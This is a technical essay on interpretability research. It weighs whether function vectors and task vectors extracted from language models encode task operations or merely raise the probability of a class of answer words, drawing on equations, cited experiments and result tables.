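# Do function vectors encode tasks, or only make certain answer words more likely?

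## What function vectors are and what the two readings claim

A function vector is a list of a few thousand numbers that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity while it processes worked examples of a task. When they add those numbers to the model's internal state during a different prompt that contains no examples, the model often performs the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, coined the name and concluded that such vectors are references to functions, much as a computer program can hold a reference to a procedure and call it later. A more modest possibility is that the vector only makes certain words, such as capital cities, more likely as answers, and the model uses its ordinary knowledge about the prompt to choose among them. These explanations differ on what the vector contains, but the model's ability to perform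 the task without examples is consistent with both.

### One example, followed through the model

A language model given the text "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" will usually continue with "Lima". It does this without being told the task and without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. This is called in-context learning. Each country-capital pair is a demonstration, and "Peru" is the query. Without the demonstrations, the prompt is just "Peru:", which could sensibly continue in many ways. This is called a zero-shot prompt.

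Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position a transformer (the architecture of every model discussed here) keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. For the last token of the prompt, Todd and colleagues write

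$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the perceptron's output and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers of 16 heads, so 448 heads in all. In the example the position to watch is the colon after "Peru". Whatever the model has extracted from the France and Japan pairs can only get there through attention heads.

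After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final state into a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Because the residual stream is a sum, each head's output adds its own contribution to every logit, and Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) use these contributions to sort heads in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. The logit lens applies the final normalization and unembedding to a state from an earlier layer to see which words already score highest. Researchers can do the same with a function vector, and the highest-scoring words are called its decoded words. The method needs no additional training, but it tends to fail at early layers, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. When it finds no relevant words, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a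 form that the unembedding cannot decode.

### How to extract a function vector

The procedure of Todd and colleagues starts from 100 prompts for a task $t$, each with ten demonstrations and a query. They keep only prompts for which the model ranks the right answer first. For every head they then average the output at the last token over this set of prompts $P_t$:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

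The prompts ask about different countries, such as Peru and Kenya, so averaging largely removes anything specific to one country, including the answer "Lima". Averaging would preserve either a rule for getting from a country to its capital or a general tendency to make capitals more likely as answers, so the averaging step doesn't show which one the vector contains.

Next comes the choice of heads. The researchers run the model on shuffled-label prompts, in which each input has a random output from the same task ("France: Lima, Japan: Paris, Peru:"). During that run they overwrite the output of one head with its average from the correct prompts and measure how much probability the right answer gains. They call the gain the causal indirect effect:

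$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ the probability that the model gives to $y$. For GPT-J they average this gain over 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each, rank all the heads, and take the top ten as the set $\mathcal{A}$. Using more than ten brought little further improvement on most tasks. Larger models get more heads, roughly in proportion to how many they have: 20 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 for the 70-billion one. The function vector is the sum of the chosen heads' averages:

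$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

They inject $v_t$ by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J), and then run the remaining layers as usual.

The ranking pools all tasks, so the vectors for capitals and antonyms come from the same ten heads and differ only in those heads' average outputs. Heads are ranked by how much they raise the probability of the right answer, which a head can do either by supplying the rule or by strengthening the preference for the right kind of word. The shuffled prompts already contain many capitals, so a head that only signals "capitals" presumably has less to add, but still something.

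Later work has changed individual steps of the method. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes a vector from a single prompt, whereas the original method averages over many. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) subtracts each head's expected output on general text from its actual output and picks the heads with the largest remainder, so it doesn't need to search for heads by patching. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) uses prompts with written instructions instead of demonstrations, and the resulting vectors still raise zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. This result is hard to explain if the vector only reflects the answer words in the demonstrations, although an instruction that mentions capitals could also create a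 preference for capitals.

### Two relatives of the function vector

In the same month, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, described a simpler object. They do not select heads. They take the whole residual-stream state at one layer $L$ and call it a task vector, $\theta$. The prompt has the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is a dummy query, there so that $\theta$ cannot contain anything about the query the model will later have to answer. They record the state at the final arrow after layer $L$, run the model again on just "Corn →", and at layer $L$ replace the state at the arrow with $\theta$. Their claim is that in-context learning splits into two parts,

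$$T([S,x]) \approx f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

where $T$ is the full model, $S$ the demonstrations and $x$ the query. ($\mathcal{A}$ here stands for the early layers that compress the demonstrations into $\theta$, not for a set of heads.) The later layers, $f$, then apply $\theta$ to the query. Over 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the substitution the models reached 10–20%.

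Replacing a state is a more drastic intervention than adding to it, because it erases whatever the first $L$ layers had collected at the arrow, and the later layers have to get the query from its own position again. But $\theta$ contains everything that was present at that position, including the prompt format and the dummy query, so it is less pure than a sum of ten heads' outputs. Todd and colleagues tried something similar, adding an average of whole residual-stream states to GPT-J. This raised zero-shot accuracy over six tasks only to 9.5%, far below what their own vector achieved. Adding rather than replacing may partly explain the weak result, since the sum of two full states is unlike anything the model normally produces.

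The version now common in steering work is a difference of averages. An intermediate form appears in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024), which averages last-token states over demonstration prompts and improves the result by mean-centering, that is, by subtracting a general average. Nadaf subtracts a more specific one:

$$\mathrm{FV}_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{\text{pos}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{\text{neg}}], \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\mathrm{FV}_\ell$$

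The positive states come from 15 inputs with correct demonstrations, and the negative states come from 15 zero-shot prompts. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels, which leaves everything that demonstrations change, including the effect of having just processed a run of capitals.

Accuracies from the different methods are not directly comparable. Nadaf tries strengths from 0.5 to 5 at many layers and reports the best result, whereas Todd and colleagues mostly fix the layer and add the vector without scaling it. Nadaf's templates also name the task, as in "The opposite of {X} is", so the operation is already in the prompt before the vector is added. Todd and colleagues' prompts contain only "Q:", the query and "A:".

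### The result that both readings have to explain

On those bare prompts, GPT-J gives the right answer 5.5% of the time, averaged over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Adding the function vector raises this to 57.5%. Accuracy rises from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B, and from 6.7% to 57.1% for GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters). An answer counts as right if its first token is the model's top choice. On 34 other tasks, GPT-J reaches 46.1% with the vectors and Llama 2 70B reaches 74.2%.

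Todd and colleagues calculate these percentages using only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten demonstrations, so 57.5% means that the vector restores a bit more than half of what demonstrations would have achieved. This is a fair measure, and when they repeated the zero-shot test on GPT-J without the filter, accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and hardly changed on the rest. Accuracy varies widely between tasks. In another comparison in the same paper, GPT-J with the vector gets 83.2% of capitals right but only 19.7% of past tenses, and the vector does very little for a few of the additional tasks, including synonyms and sentiment.

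The method also does not work on every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to produce zero-shot performance on Google's Gemma 3 models. The paper suggests that the way those models normalize their states, together with a residual stream that grows from layer to layer, may make an unscaled vector too small to have much effect. If so, the failure has more to do with the vector's size than with what it encodes.

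The jump from 5.5% to 57.5% shows that the vector carries something about the task that the bare prompt lacks. But the bare prompt specifies neither which operation to perform nor what kind of word should come next, and supplying either might be enough for "Peru" to yield "Lima". *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) makes a related criticism of this literature, that successful steering does not by itself distinguish a fixed task direction from an operation whose effect depends on the input.

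### The readings stated exactly

On the task reading, the function vector specifies an operation, such as "give the capital of", and later layers apply it to the query. Todd and colleagues hold a version of this view in which the vector triggers a procedure but does not perform it. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) uses the example of antonyms, saying that the vector encodes the abstract notion of finding an antonym rather than particular pairs of words. Nadaf describes function vectors as computational instructions rather than answer directions.

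The priming reading needs a little notation. Let $s(y\mid x)$ be the logit of word $y$ after query $x$ in the zero-shot prompt. Then injecting $v_t$ has the effect

$$s(y \mid x, v_t) \approx s(y\mid x) + b_t(y)$$

where $b_t$ is an answer prior, high for every capital and low for other words, and the same whatever the query. "Lima" wins after "Peru" because the prior lifts all capitals together and the model already associated Peru with Lima more than with the others.

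This differs from an older idea, which Todd and colleagues argue against, that the vector is a fixed offset between word representations, so that adding it to "hot" gives "cold". They point out that one antonym vector works in both directions. If it were an offset, then $\text{hot}+v=\text{cold}$ and $\text{cold}+v=\text{hot}$, so $2v=0$ and the two words would have identical representations. This argument rules out a fixed offset but not the priming reading. In the formula above, the query contributes separately through $s(y\mid x)$, and since each word already suggests the other, the same prior over adjectives could work for both.

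Yang, Cho and Inoue come closest to defending the priming reading. They adopt a distinction between task recognition, which is identifying the set of possible answers, and task learning, which is working out which answer belongs to which input. Despite the name, a vector that achieves only task recognition supports the priming reading, not the task reading. They trace poor zero-shot accuracy mainly to failed recognition, and find that vectors built from the heads that push the state towards the label words restore much of the accuracy. But their main experiments use classification with two to six fixed labels, where knowing the options is already a large part of solving the task. In a review-writing task, which has no fixed set of answers, vectors from the task-learning heads did better.

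The intermediate reading adds a term:

$$s(y \mid x, v_t) \approx s(y\mid x) + b_t(y) + r_t(x,y)$$

Any change in the logits can be split into a part that is the same for every query and a remainder $r_t$ that depends on the query. The intermediate reading is therefore hardly ever false, and it is more useful to ask how many correct answers would disappear without $r_t$. Even a large remainder would not by itself establish the task reading, because a vector that only made the model stick more closely to the query would also produce one, and that remainder would be much the same for every task. The task reading requires $r_t$ to differ between tasks as the operations do. Todd and colleagues are closer to the intermediate reading than their title suggests, since they grant that the vectors often encode the task's output vocabulary and argue only that this is insufficient.

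Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an injected task vector works like a single demonstration blended from the original ones. With blending weights $\beta$, the vector holds a mixture of the inputs, $X\beta$, and a mixture of the outputs, $Y\beta$. If the demonstrations pair countries with capitals, it holds something like an average country and an average capital. In the simplified linear transformers they analyse, the resulting rule is the matrix $Y\beta(X\beta)^\top$, which has rank one, so it responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. On this account, a task vector encodes more than a list of favoured answers, because it also represents the input, but much less than an arbitrary operation.

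Small transformers can apparently carry an operation in a vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained three-layer transformers from scratch on linear regression, where the task is a hidden weight vector $w$ and the answer is $w^\top x$. Moving one internal state from a prompt with examples to a prompt without them reduced the squared error to about 0.25, against roughly 1.2 for guessing. A fixed preference for certain outputs could not produce this improvement, because the answers centre on zero for every $w$. However, the encoding was often noisy, and it emerged only with some prompt formats. A toy network trained only on regression also provides little evidence about how GPT-J handles capitals, where a vector could work just by making certain answer words more likely.

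### What each reading predicts

| | Task reading | Priming reading | Intermediate reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded words | No firm expectation: answer words, words about the task, or nothing legible | Answer words, and any other vector with the same decoded words works equally well | Answer words for many tasks, but a vector built to match them does only part of the work |
| Injection depth | Early or middle layers only, since later layers must still carry out the operation | Any layer, up to the last | Correct answers need early or middle layers; a general lift of answer words survives later injection |
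| Dependence on the query | "Lima" gains most after "Peru", "Nairobi" after "Kenya" | Every capital's logit rises by the same amount after every query | A common rise, plus an extra one for the right answer |
| Tasks that share an answer class | Vectors for "next day" and "previous day" give different answers to "Monday" | The two vectors are interchangeable | The answers differ, with many mix-ups |
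| New contexts | The operation carries over wherever the text supplies a query | Answer words rise everywhere, but the right one wins only where the text already favours it | The kind of answer carries over more reliably than the right answer |

The first two rows are weaker tests than they look, because they distinguish the two readings only if a priming vector acts directly on the output, travelling up the residual stream to the unembedding. A priming vector could also work indirectly, by activating components in the middle layers that then make capitals more likely. Such a vector need not decode to capitals, and it would stop working when injected too late, as we would expect under the task reading. The collapse of the effect in late layers is evidence that the vector triggers a computation, as Todd and colleagues argue, but that computation could be one that only makes capitals more likely.

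A pure answer prior would find it harder to imitate dependence on the query, provided that the comparison uses logits. If the vector raises the logits of all capitals equally, it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. After "Peru", "Lima" starts out more likely than "Nairobi", so it gains far more percentage points even if the vector is a pure answer prior. An experimenter who looked only at probabilities might wrongly conclude that the vector's own effect depends on the query.

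Tasks that share the same possible answers but require different operations separate the two readings most clearly. The data of Todd and colleagues already include suitable pairs, such as finding the next or the previous item in sequences of days, months and letters. If the "next" and "previous" vectors reliably make the model answer "Monday" with different days, a shared preference for names of days cannot explain the difference.

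## How a preference for certain answer words can produce correct answers

When each query has only one sensible answer in the answer class, as with countries and their capitals, a preference for that class that is the same for every query might be enough for the model to answer correctly.

Let $p_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the unsteered model gives to word $y$ after query $x$, and let $b(y)$ be the amount that the injected vector adds to the logit of $y$. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, so adding to a logit multiplies a probability:

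$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{b(y)}}{\sum_{w} p_0(w\mid x)\,e^{b(w)}} \;\propto\; p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{b(y)}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. The boost $b(y)$ does not depend on $x$, so any link between the query and its answer has to come from $p_0$, the model before the injection.

Suppose that after "Japan:" the unsteered model gives Tokyo 5%, Paris 0.1%, and the remaining 94.9% to words that are not capitals. Adding 4 to every capital's logit multiplies each capital's weight by $e^4 \approx 54.6$.

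| | Before | Factor | Weight | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 5% | 54.6 | 2.730 | 73.1% |
| Paris | 0.1% | 54.6 | 0.055 | 1.5% |
| All non-capitals | 94.9% | 1 | 0.949 | 25.4% |

Tokyo is now clearly the most likely answer, although $b$ contains no country-capital pairs, only the number 4 for each capital. The unsteered model already made Tokyo 50 times as likely as Paris after "Japan:", and boosting both equally keeps the ratio at 50. The same $b$ would work for Peru and Lima.

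Todd and colleagues count only the model's top choice, so a much smaller boost can be enough. If the most likely non-capital after "Japan:" had 20%, adding 1.5 to every capital's logit would put Tokyo at about 19% and the non-capital at about 17%. The answer would then be scored as right instead of wrong, even though Tokyo was already a strong candidate. A model's zero-shot accuracy can therefore be near zero even if it ranks the right capital second or third on every query.

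A vector that encoded "give the capital of" would also make Tokyo the top answer, so even perfect accuracy on such a task would not show which reading is correct.

### When an answer prior is enough

Take any two words $y$ and $y'$. The boost changes their relative probability by a factor that is the same for every query:

$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y'\mid x)} = \frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p_0(y'\mid x)}\; e^{\,b(y)-b(y')}$$

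If every word in the answer class gets the same logit boost, the ratios between the capitals' probabilities don't change, and neither does their ranking. The right capital then ranks first if and only if it already outranks all other capitals in the bare prompt and the boost exceeds the logit gap between it and the best word outside the class.

This puts a ceiling on the accuracy an equal boost can achieve. A researcher can measure that ceiling without injecting anything, by running the bare prompts, ignoring every word that is not a capital, and counting how often the right capital comes first. A function vector that scores well above the ceiling must be doing more than boosting all capitals equally. One that scores at or below it may encode the task or may only make capitals more likely.

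A fixed prior that boosts some words more than others can also remove a general bias towards famous words. Suppose, in another invented case, that after "Kenya:" the model gives London 2% and Nairobi 1%, because London is common in all kinds of text. An equal boost would make "London" the answer. A boost that favours Nairobi over London by more than $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ would make it "Nairobi". With that same boost, "England:" would still yield "London" if the association is strong enough, so the prior can correct the bias without containing any country-capital pairs.

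Several of the tasks in Todd and colleagues' main experiment seem well suited to this mechanism. The French word most strongly associated with "dog" is probably "chien", and the past-tense verb most strongly associated with "run" is probably "ran". Tests would be needed to establish whether the model has these associations on a bare prompt, with only "Q:" and "A:" around the word, and the results may differ a lot from task to task.

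A preference for certain answer words fails to distinguish tasks that share the same answer words, such as naming the next day and naming the previous day. Boosting all days equally leaves the model's first choice among them unchanged, and no fixed set of boosts, even unequal ones, can produce the correct answer for every item in a cycle in both directions. The mechanism also fails when the model has no useful association to start from, as when a prompt uses arbitrary symbols as labels.

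### Layers that promote groups of words

There were reasons to expect something like an answer prior before anyone had extracted a function vector. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, studied the multilayer perceptrons of GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. A perceptron's output is a weighted sum of vectors, $\sum_i m_i v_i$. The vectors $v_i$ are part of the model's weights and never change, while the coefficients $m_i$ depend on the text. If $e_w$ is the row of the unembedding that scores word $w$, adding one of these terms to a state $h$ gives

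$$p(w \mid h + m_i v_i) \;\propto\; \exp(e_w\cdot h)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$$

This equation has the same form as an answer prior, with $b(w) = m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i$. Each vector $v_i$ has a fixed score for every word, and the text determines only the coefficient $m_i$ that multiplies those scores. The equation omits normalization and describes the distribution decoded at that layer, which later layers can still change.

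To find out which words the vectors promote, graduate students examined the 30 highest-scoring words for each vector in a random sample and looked for patterns shared by at least four words. They assigned 37% of the words to a pattern in GPT-2 and 55% in WikiLM, compared with 16% and 23% for random vectors. The top words for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi", and those for another included units such as "kg", "yards" and "pounds". A vector that promotes the names of capital cities would be similar.

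Geva and colleagues also steered GPT-2 with such vectors. They picked ten that promote words like "safe" and "thank" and set their coefficients to 3 for every text. On prompts that tend to produce toxic continuations, the share of toxic ones fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. So promoting the same group of words in every context can change a model's behaviour considerably, though reducing toxicity requires much less precision than naming the right capital.

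Function vectors come from attention heads, which this study did not cover. They are also sums, and sums were harder to interpret. For whole perceptron outputs in GPT-2, only 11.8% of words fitted a pattern, excluding punctuation and very common words.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to all the weights of a transformer, mostly in GPT-2. In each attention head, one matrix determines how the information the head collects affects what it adds to the residual stream. Translated into vocabulary terms, this matrix becomes a table of word pairs. In a few hand-picked heads, the researchers found pairs related by gender, geography or part of speech, among other things. I think this gives some support to both readings, because a head that outputs place names could supply an answer prior, while a table that links particular inputs to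 particular outputs is closer to an operation.

One result from Dar and colleagues fits the vocabulary picture less well. They fine-tuned the top layers of a small GPT-2 on film reviews and decoded the changes in the weights. In most matrices the changes corresponded to words such as "amazing" and "incompetence", but not in the matrices that write to the residual stream, which include those that produce the heads' outputs. Dar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not exclude factors beyond the vocabulary. Nadaf later observed that decoding tends to fail at early layers, which is another reason not to assume that everything in a model's states is a list of favoured words.

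### Demonstrations with wrong labels

Experiments with deliberately wrong demonstrations also supported the priming reading. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set lowered performance by only 0–5 percentage points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by a further 5–16 points when the models predicted the label from the input, as they usually do. Taking the inputs from unrelated text also lowered performance in most set-ups. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by conveying the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, while the link between inputs and labels comes largely from pretraining.

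This sounds like the priming reading applied to whole prompts, but the comparison is complicated because the models could choose only among the permitted labels. An equal boost to "positive" and "negative" would not change the choice between them, so it cannot explain any of the improvement over prompts without demonstrations. An unequal boost might explain some of it, by correcting a model that answers "positive" too often. The demonstrations could also have changed how the model processed the query. And GPT-J, the smallest model in Todd and colleagues' study, was no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets when it predicted labels in the usual way, so wrong labels could do little to lower its accuracy there.

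The shuffled-label prompts of Todd and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. GPT-J gets 39.1% of answers right on these prompts over the same six tasks, compared with 5.5% on zero-shot prompts. Pairs such as "France: Lima" show the format and the kind of answer without showing which capital belongs to which country, and that alone recovers a good part of the accuracy. But adding the function vector to the shuffled prompts raises accuracy to 90.8%. A defender of the priming reading would have to explain this second increase by arguing that the shuffled answers create only a weak preference for the answer class, which the vector then strengthens.

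Even when correct pairs are unnecessary, the model may be using more than the answer words. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define task recognition as the case in which the pairing makes no difference to the prediction:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i,y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Under this definition, the model recognizes the task from an unordered collection of inputs and another of outputs, then applies what it learned in pretraining. A collection of countries and a collection of capitals might well be enough to identify the operation "give the capital of". Task recognition in this sense is compatible with the task reading. Only Yang and colleagues' narrower usage, which concerns just the set of possible answers, matches the priming reading.

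Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even models with 350 million parameters did better than chance, and neither larger models nor more demonstrations helped much. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with digits and assigned the digits anew for every prompt. Even digits carry associations from pretraining ("0" leans towards negative, for example), but because the right digit changes from prompt to prompt, neither these associations nor a fixed preference for certain digits can help on average. Small models mostly did worse in this setting than with random labels, but performance rose steeply with size. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models in the study were as accurate as with ordinary, correct labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been mapping the digits back to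 familiar concepts, which would be a more advanced form of recognition.

Later work weakened the claim that correct labels hardly matter. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the insensitivity to labels reported by Min and colleagues does not hold consistently across experimental settings. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the demonstrations, which reverses the mapping but leaves the set of labels unchanged. An equal boost to both labels would have left accuracy unchanged. Instead, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the true labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed mapping. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

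Newer models of moderate size show a similar partial effect. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on film-review sentiment fell from 92.5% with eight correct demonstrations to 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The flipped demonstrations influenced the model, but not enough to reverse its answers. When the task was to detect duplicate questions, however, flipped demonstrations raised accuracy from 40.6% with no demonstrations to 71.6%. They may have corrected a bias towards one of the two labels, which a fixed $b$ could also do.

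*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports mixed results. Models use the labels in the prompt and can even learn new tasks from them, but they never fully overcome the label relationships acquired in pretraining. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, so the balance between them in one model may be a poor guide to the balance in another. All of these experiments changed prompts, and none injected a vector. A full prompt could convey the pairing of inputs with labels even if the vector extracted from it does not.

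### The narrow claim and the wide one

The priming reading also has a looser version, on which the vector works by making certain answers more likely. This wide claim is true of every intervention. For any steered distribution $p$, we can define

$$b(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

and then $p(y\mid x) = p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{b(x,y)}$ holds automatically. It holds for a vector that encodes a perfect rule for capitals, where $b$ would be large for Tokyo after "Japan" and for Nairobi after "Kenya". It also holds for a random vector that ruins the output. No experiment could refute the wide claim, so it cannot compete with the task reading.

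The narrow claim is that $b$ is the same for every query. This is nearly true by construction for a vector injected just before the unembedding, because the vector adds the same scores to the logits for every query, apart from the effect of normalization. For a vector injected a third of the way through the model, the claim could be false, because it depends on how the remaining layers respond.

The word "prior" can hide this difference. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model steering as a change in the prior probability of a latent concept $c$ relative to its complement $c'$, while demonstrations supply evidence:

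$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

Steering changes the first term on the right by an amount that does not depend on the input, much as $b$ does not depend on the query. But the prior here is over concepts, not words. In their main experiments the concepts are personas, and the language model has to say whether it would make a given statement. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a fixed preference for "Yes" would help on one half and hurt on the other. Their model predicted the held-out answer probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an average correlation of 0.98. If the concept were "give the capital of", raising its prior would be the task reading in Bayesian terms. Evidence that steering acts like a change of prior therefore supports the priming reading only if the prior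 is over answer words.

It seems fair to relax the narrow claim in one respect. The coefficients in Geva and colleagues' equation vary with the text, and an answer prior might likewise be stronger after "Peru" than after "banana". We can write this as $b(x,y) = m(x)\,g(y)$, with $m(x) \ge 0$. The vector then changes the log odds of Tokyo against Nairobi by

$$m(x)\,[\,g(\text{Tokyo}) - g(\text{Nairobi})\,]$$

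A fixed preference for certain words may be stronger for some queries than for others, but it always shifts the odds between two words in the same direction. It therefore cannot explain a vector that shifts the odds towards Tokyo over Nairobi after "Japan" and towards Nairobi over Tokyo after "Kenya".

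## How the answers in the demonstrations enter the vector

A function vector can only contain what the selected attention heads collect from the prompt. Todd and colleagues found that, from the last token, GPT-J's ten selected heads attend most strongly to the output words of the demonstrations. In "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the heads therefore take most of their information from the positions of "Paris" and "Tokyo". We would expect this if the vector stored information about which answer words are likely.

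The output of a head at the last position is a weighted sum,

$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i\, W h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the residual-stream state at position $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on that position, and $W$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. A large weight on "Paris" means that the head uses the state at that position, but that state contains more than the word "Paris". Most of the ten heads are in the early-middle layers, and by then previous layers may have added information about "France", or about how the two words are related.

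Dong and colleagues provide some evidence that a pretrained language model seems to combine each input with its output first, at the output's position, and only then pool the results. They measured how much each attention connection mattered for the final answer by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. At layer 10, each output word depended mainly on its own input-output pair. At layer 12, the final arrow depended on all the output words, and layer 13 was the best place to inject a task vector. If so, attention to the answers is compatible with both readings, and the choice between them depends on how much information about the pairing remains after pooling.

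### A task vector as one blended demonstration

The conjecture of Dong and colleagues, that a task vector works like a single demonstration blended from the original ones, comes from an analysis of transformers with linear attention trained on regression. Each demonstration consists of three tokens: an input $x_i$, an arrow, and an output $y_i$. They prove that the training loss has points where the gradient vanishes, or comes arbitrarily close to zero, and where the first layer does two things. It merges each $x_i$ with its $y_i$, and it writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations at each arrow. The proof doesn't guarantee that training ends up there, but the weights they obtained by training closely resembled the predicted ones. Apart from two scaling constants, the state at the arrow is

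$$z = \begin{bmatrix} X\beta \\ Y\beta \end{bmatrix}$$

with the blended input in the top half and the blended output in the bottom half.

It's easy to see why such a blend would decode to answer words. Write each output as $y_i = c + d_i$, where $c$ is what the representations of all capitals have in common and $d_i$ is what distinguishes one capital from another. If the weights add up to one, then

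$$Y\beta = c + \sum_i \beta_i d_i$$

With many demonstrations, the distinguishing parts tend to cancel, leaving $c$. The unembedding then gives high scores to capitals in general, including "Lima", which appears in none of the demonstrations. This assumes that the blended output reaches the unembedding in roughly the form in which the model represents words, and that may not be true in GPT-J.

The linear model also specifies what the vector does to a new query $x$. The prediction is

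$$Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top x = \big[(X\beta)\cdot x\big]\; Y\beta$$

The bracket is a single number that measures how similar the query is to the average input, so the query controls only how strongly the blended output appears in the prediction. The result is the relaxed answer prior $m(x)\,g(y)$, with $m(x) = (X\beta)\cdot x$, except that $m$ can now be negative. As long as $m$ is positive for all countries, such a vector cannot favour both Lima after "Peru" and Nairobi after "Kenya".

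A linear blend also loses the information about which output goes with which input. If all demonstrations have equal weight, "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris" gives the same $X\beta$ and $Y\beta$ as the correct pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the large gain Todd and colleagues got by adding function vectors to shuffled-label prompts, which already contain the same kinds of inputs and outputs.

If the conjecture is right, injecting a task vector should help about as much as one real demonstration. It did in the linear transformers. Dong and colleagues also tested Llama 13B, building each vector from ten demonstrations. On knowledge tasks, the model reached 68.8% accuracy with the vector and 69.5% with one real demonstration. On linguistic tasks such as forming plurals, however, it reached 85.2% with the vector, 56.2% with one demonstration and 76.8% with two. A blend of ten may be a better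 demonstration than most individual ones. But a single real demonstration such as "France: Paris" might indicate to a language model which operation to perform, so a vector that acts like a demonstration doesn't necessarily act like an answer prior.

### The predicted failure on two-way mappings

All outputs of the rank-one matrix $Y\beta(X\beta)^\top$ are multiples of a single vector. Dong and colleagues derive a test from this, in which one prompt mixes a task with its inverse. For example, "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" mixes changing letters to upper case with changing them to lower case. The correct rule maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix $M$ can do this only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Since $y = Mx$ and $x = My$ are multiples of the same vector, $y = kx$ for some number $k$. Then $x = My = kMx = ky = k^2x$, so $k$ is 1 or −1.

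They tested Llama 7B with ten demonstrations per prompt. "Both ways" in the table refers to the mixed task.

| Task | Task vector, one way | Task vector, reverse | Task vector, both ways | Full prompt, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower / upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English / French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| English / Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| Present / gerund | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
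| Present / past | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Singular / plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Antonyms | | | 73% | 83% |
| Copying letters | | | 98% | 100% |

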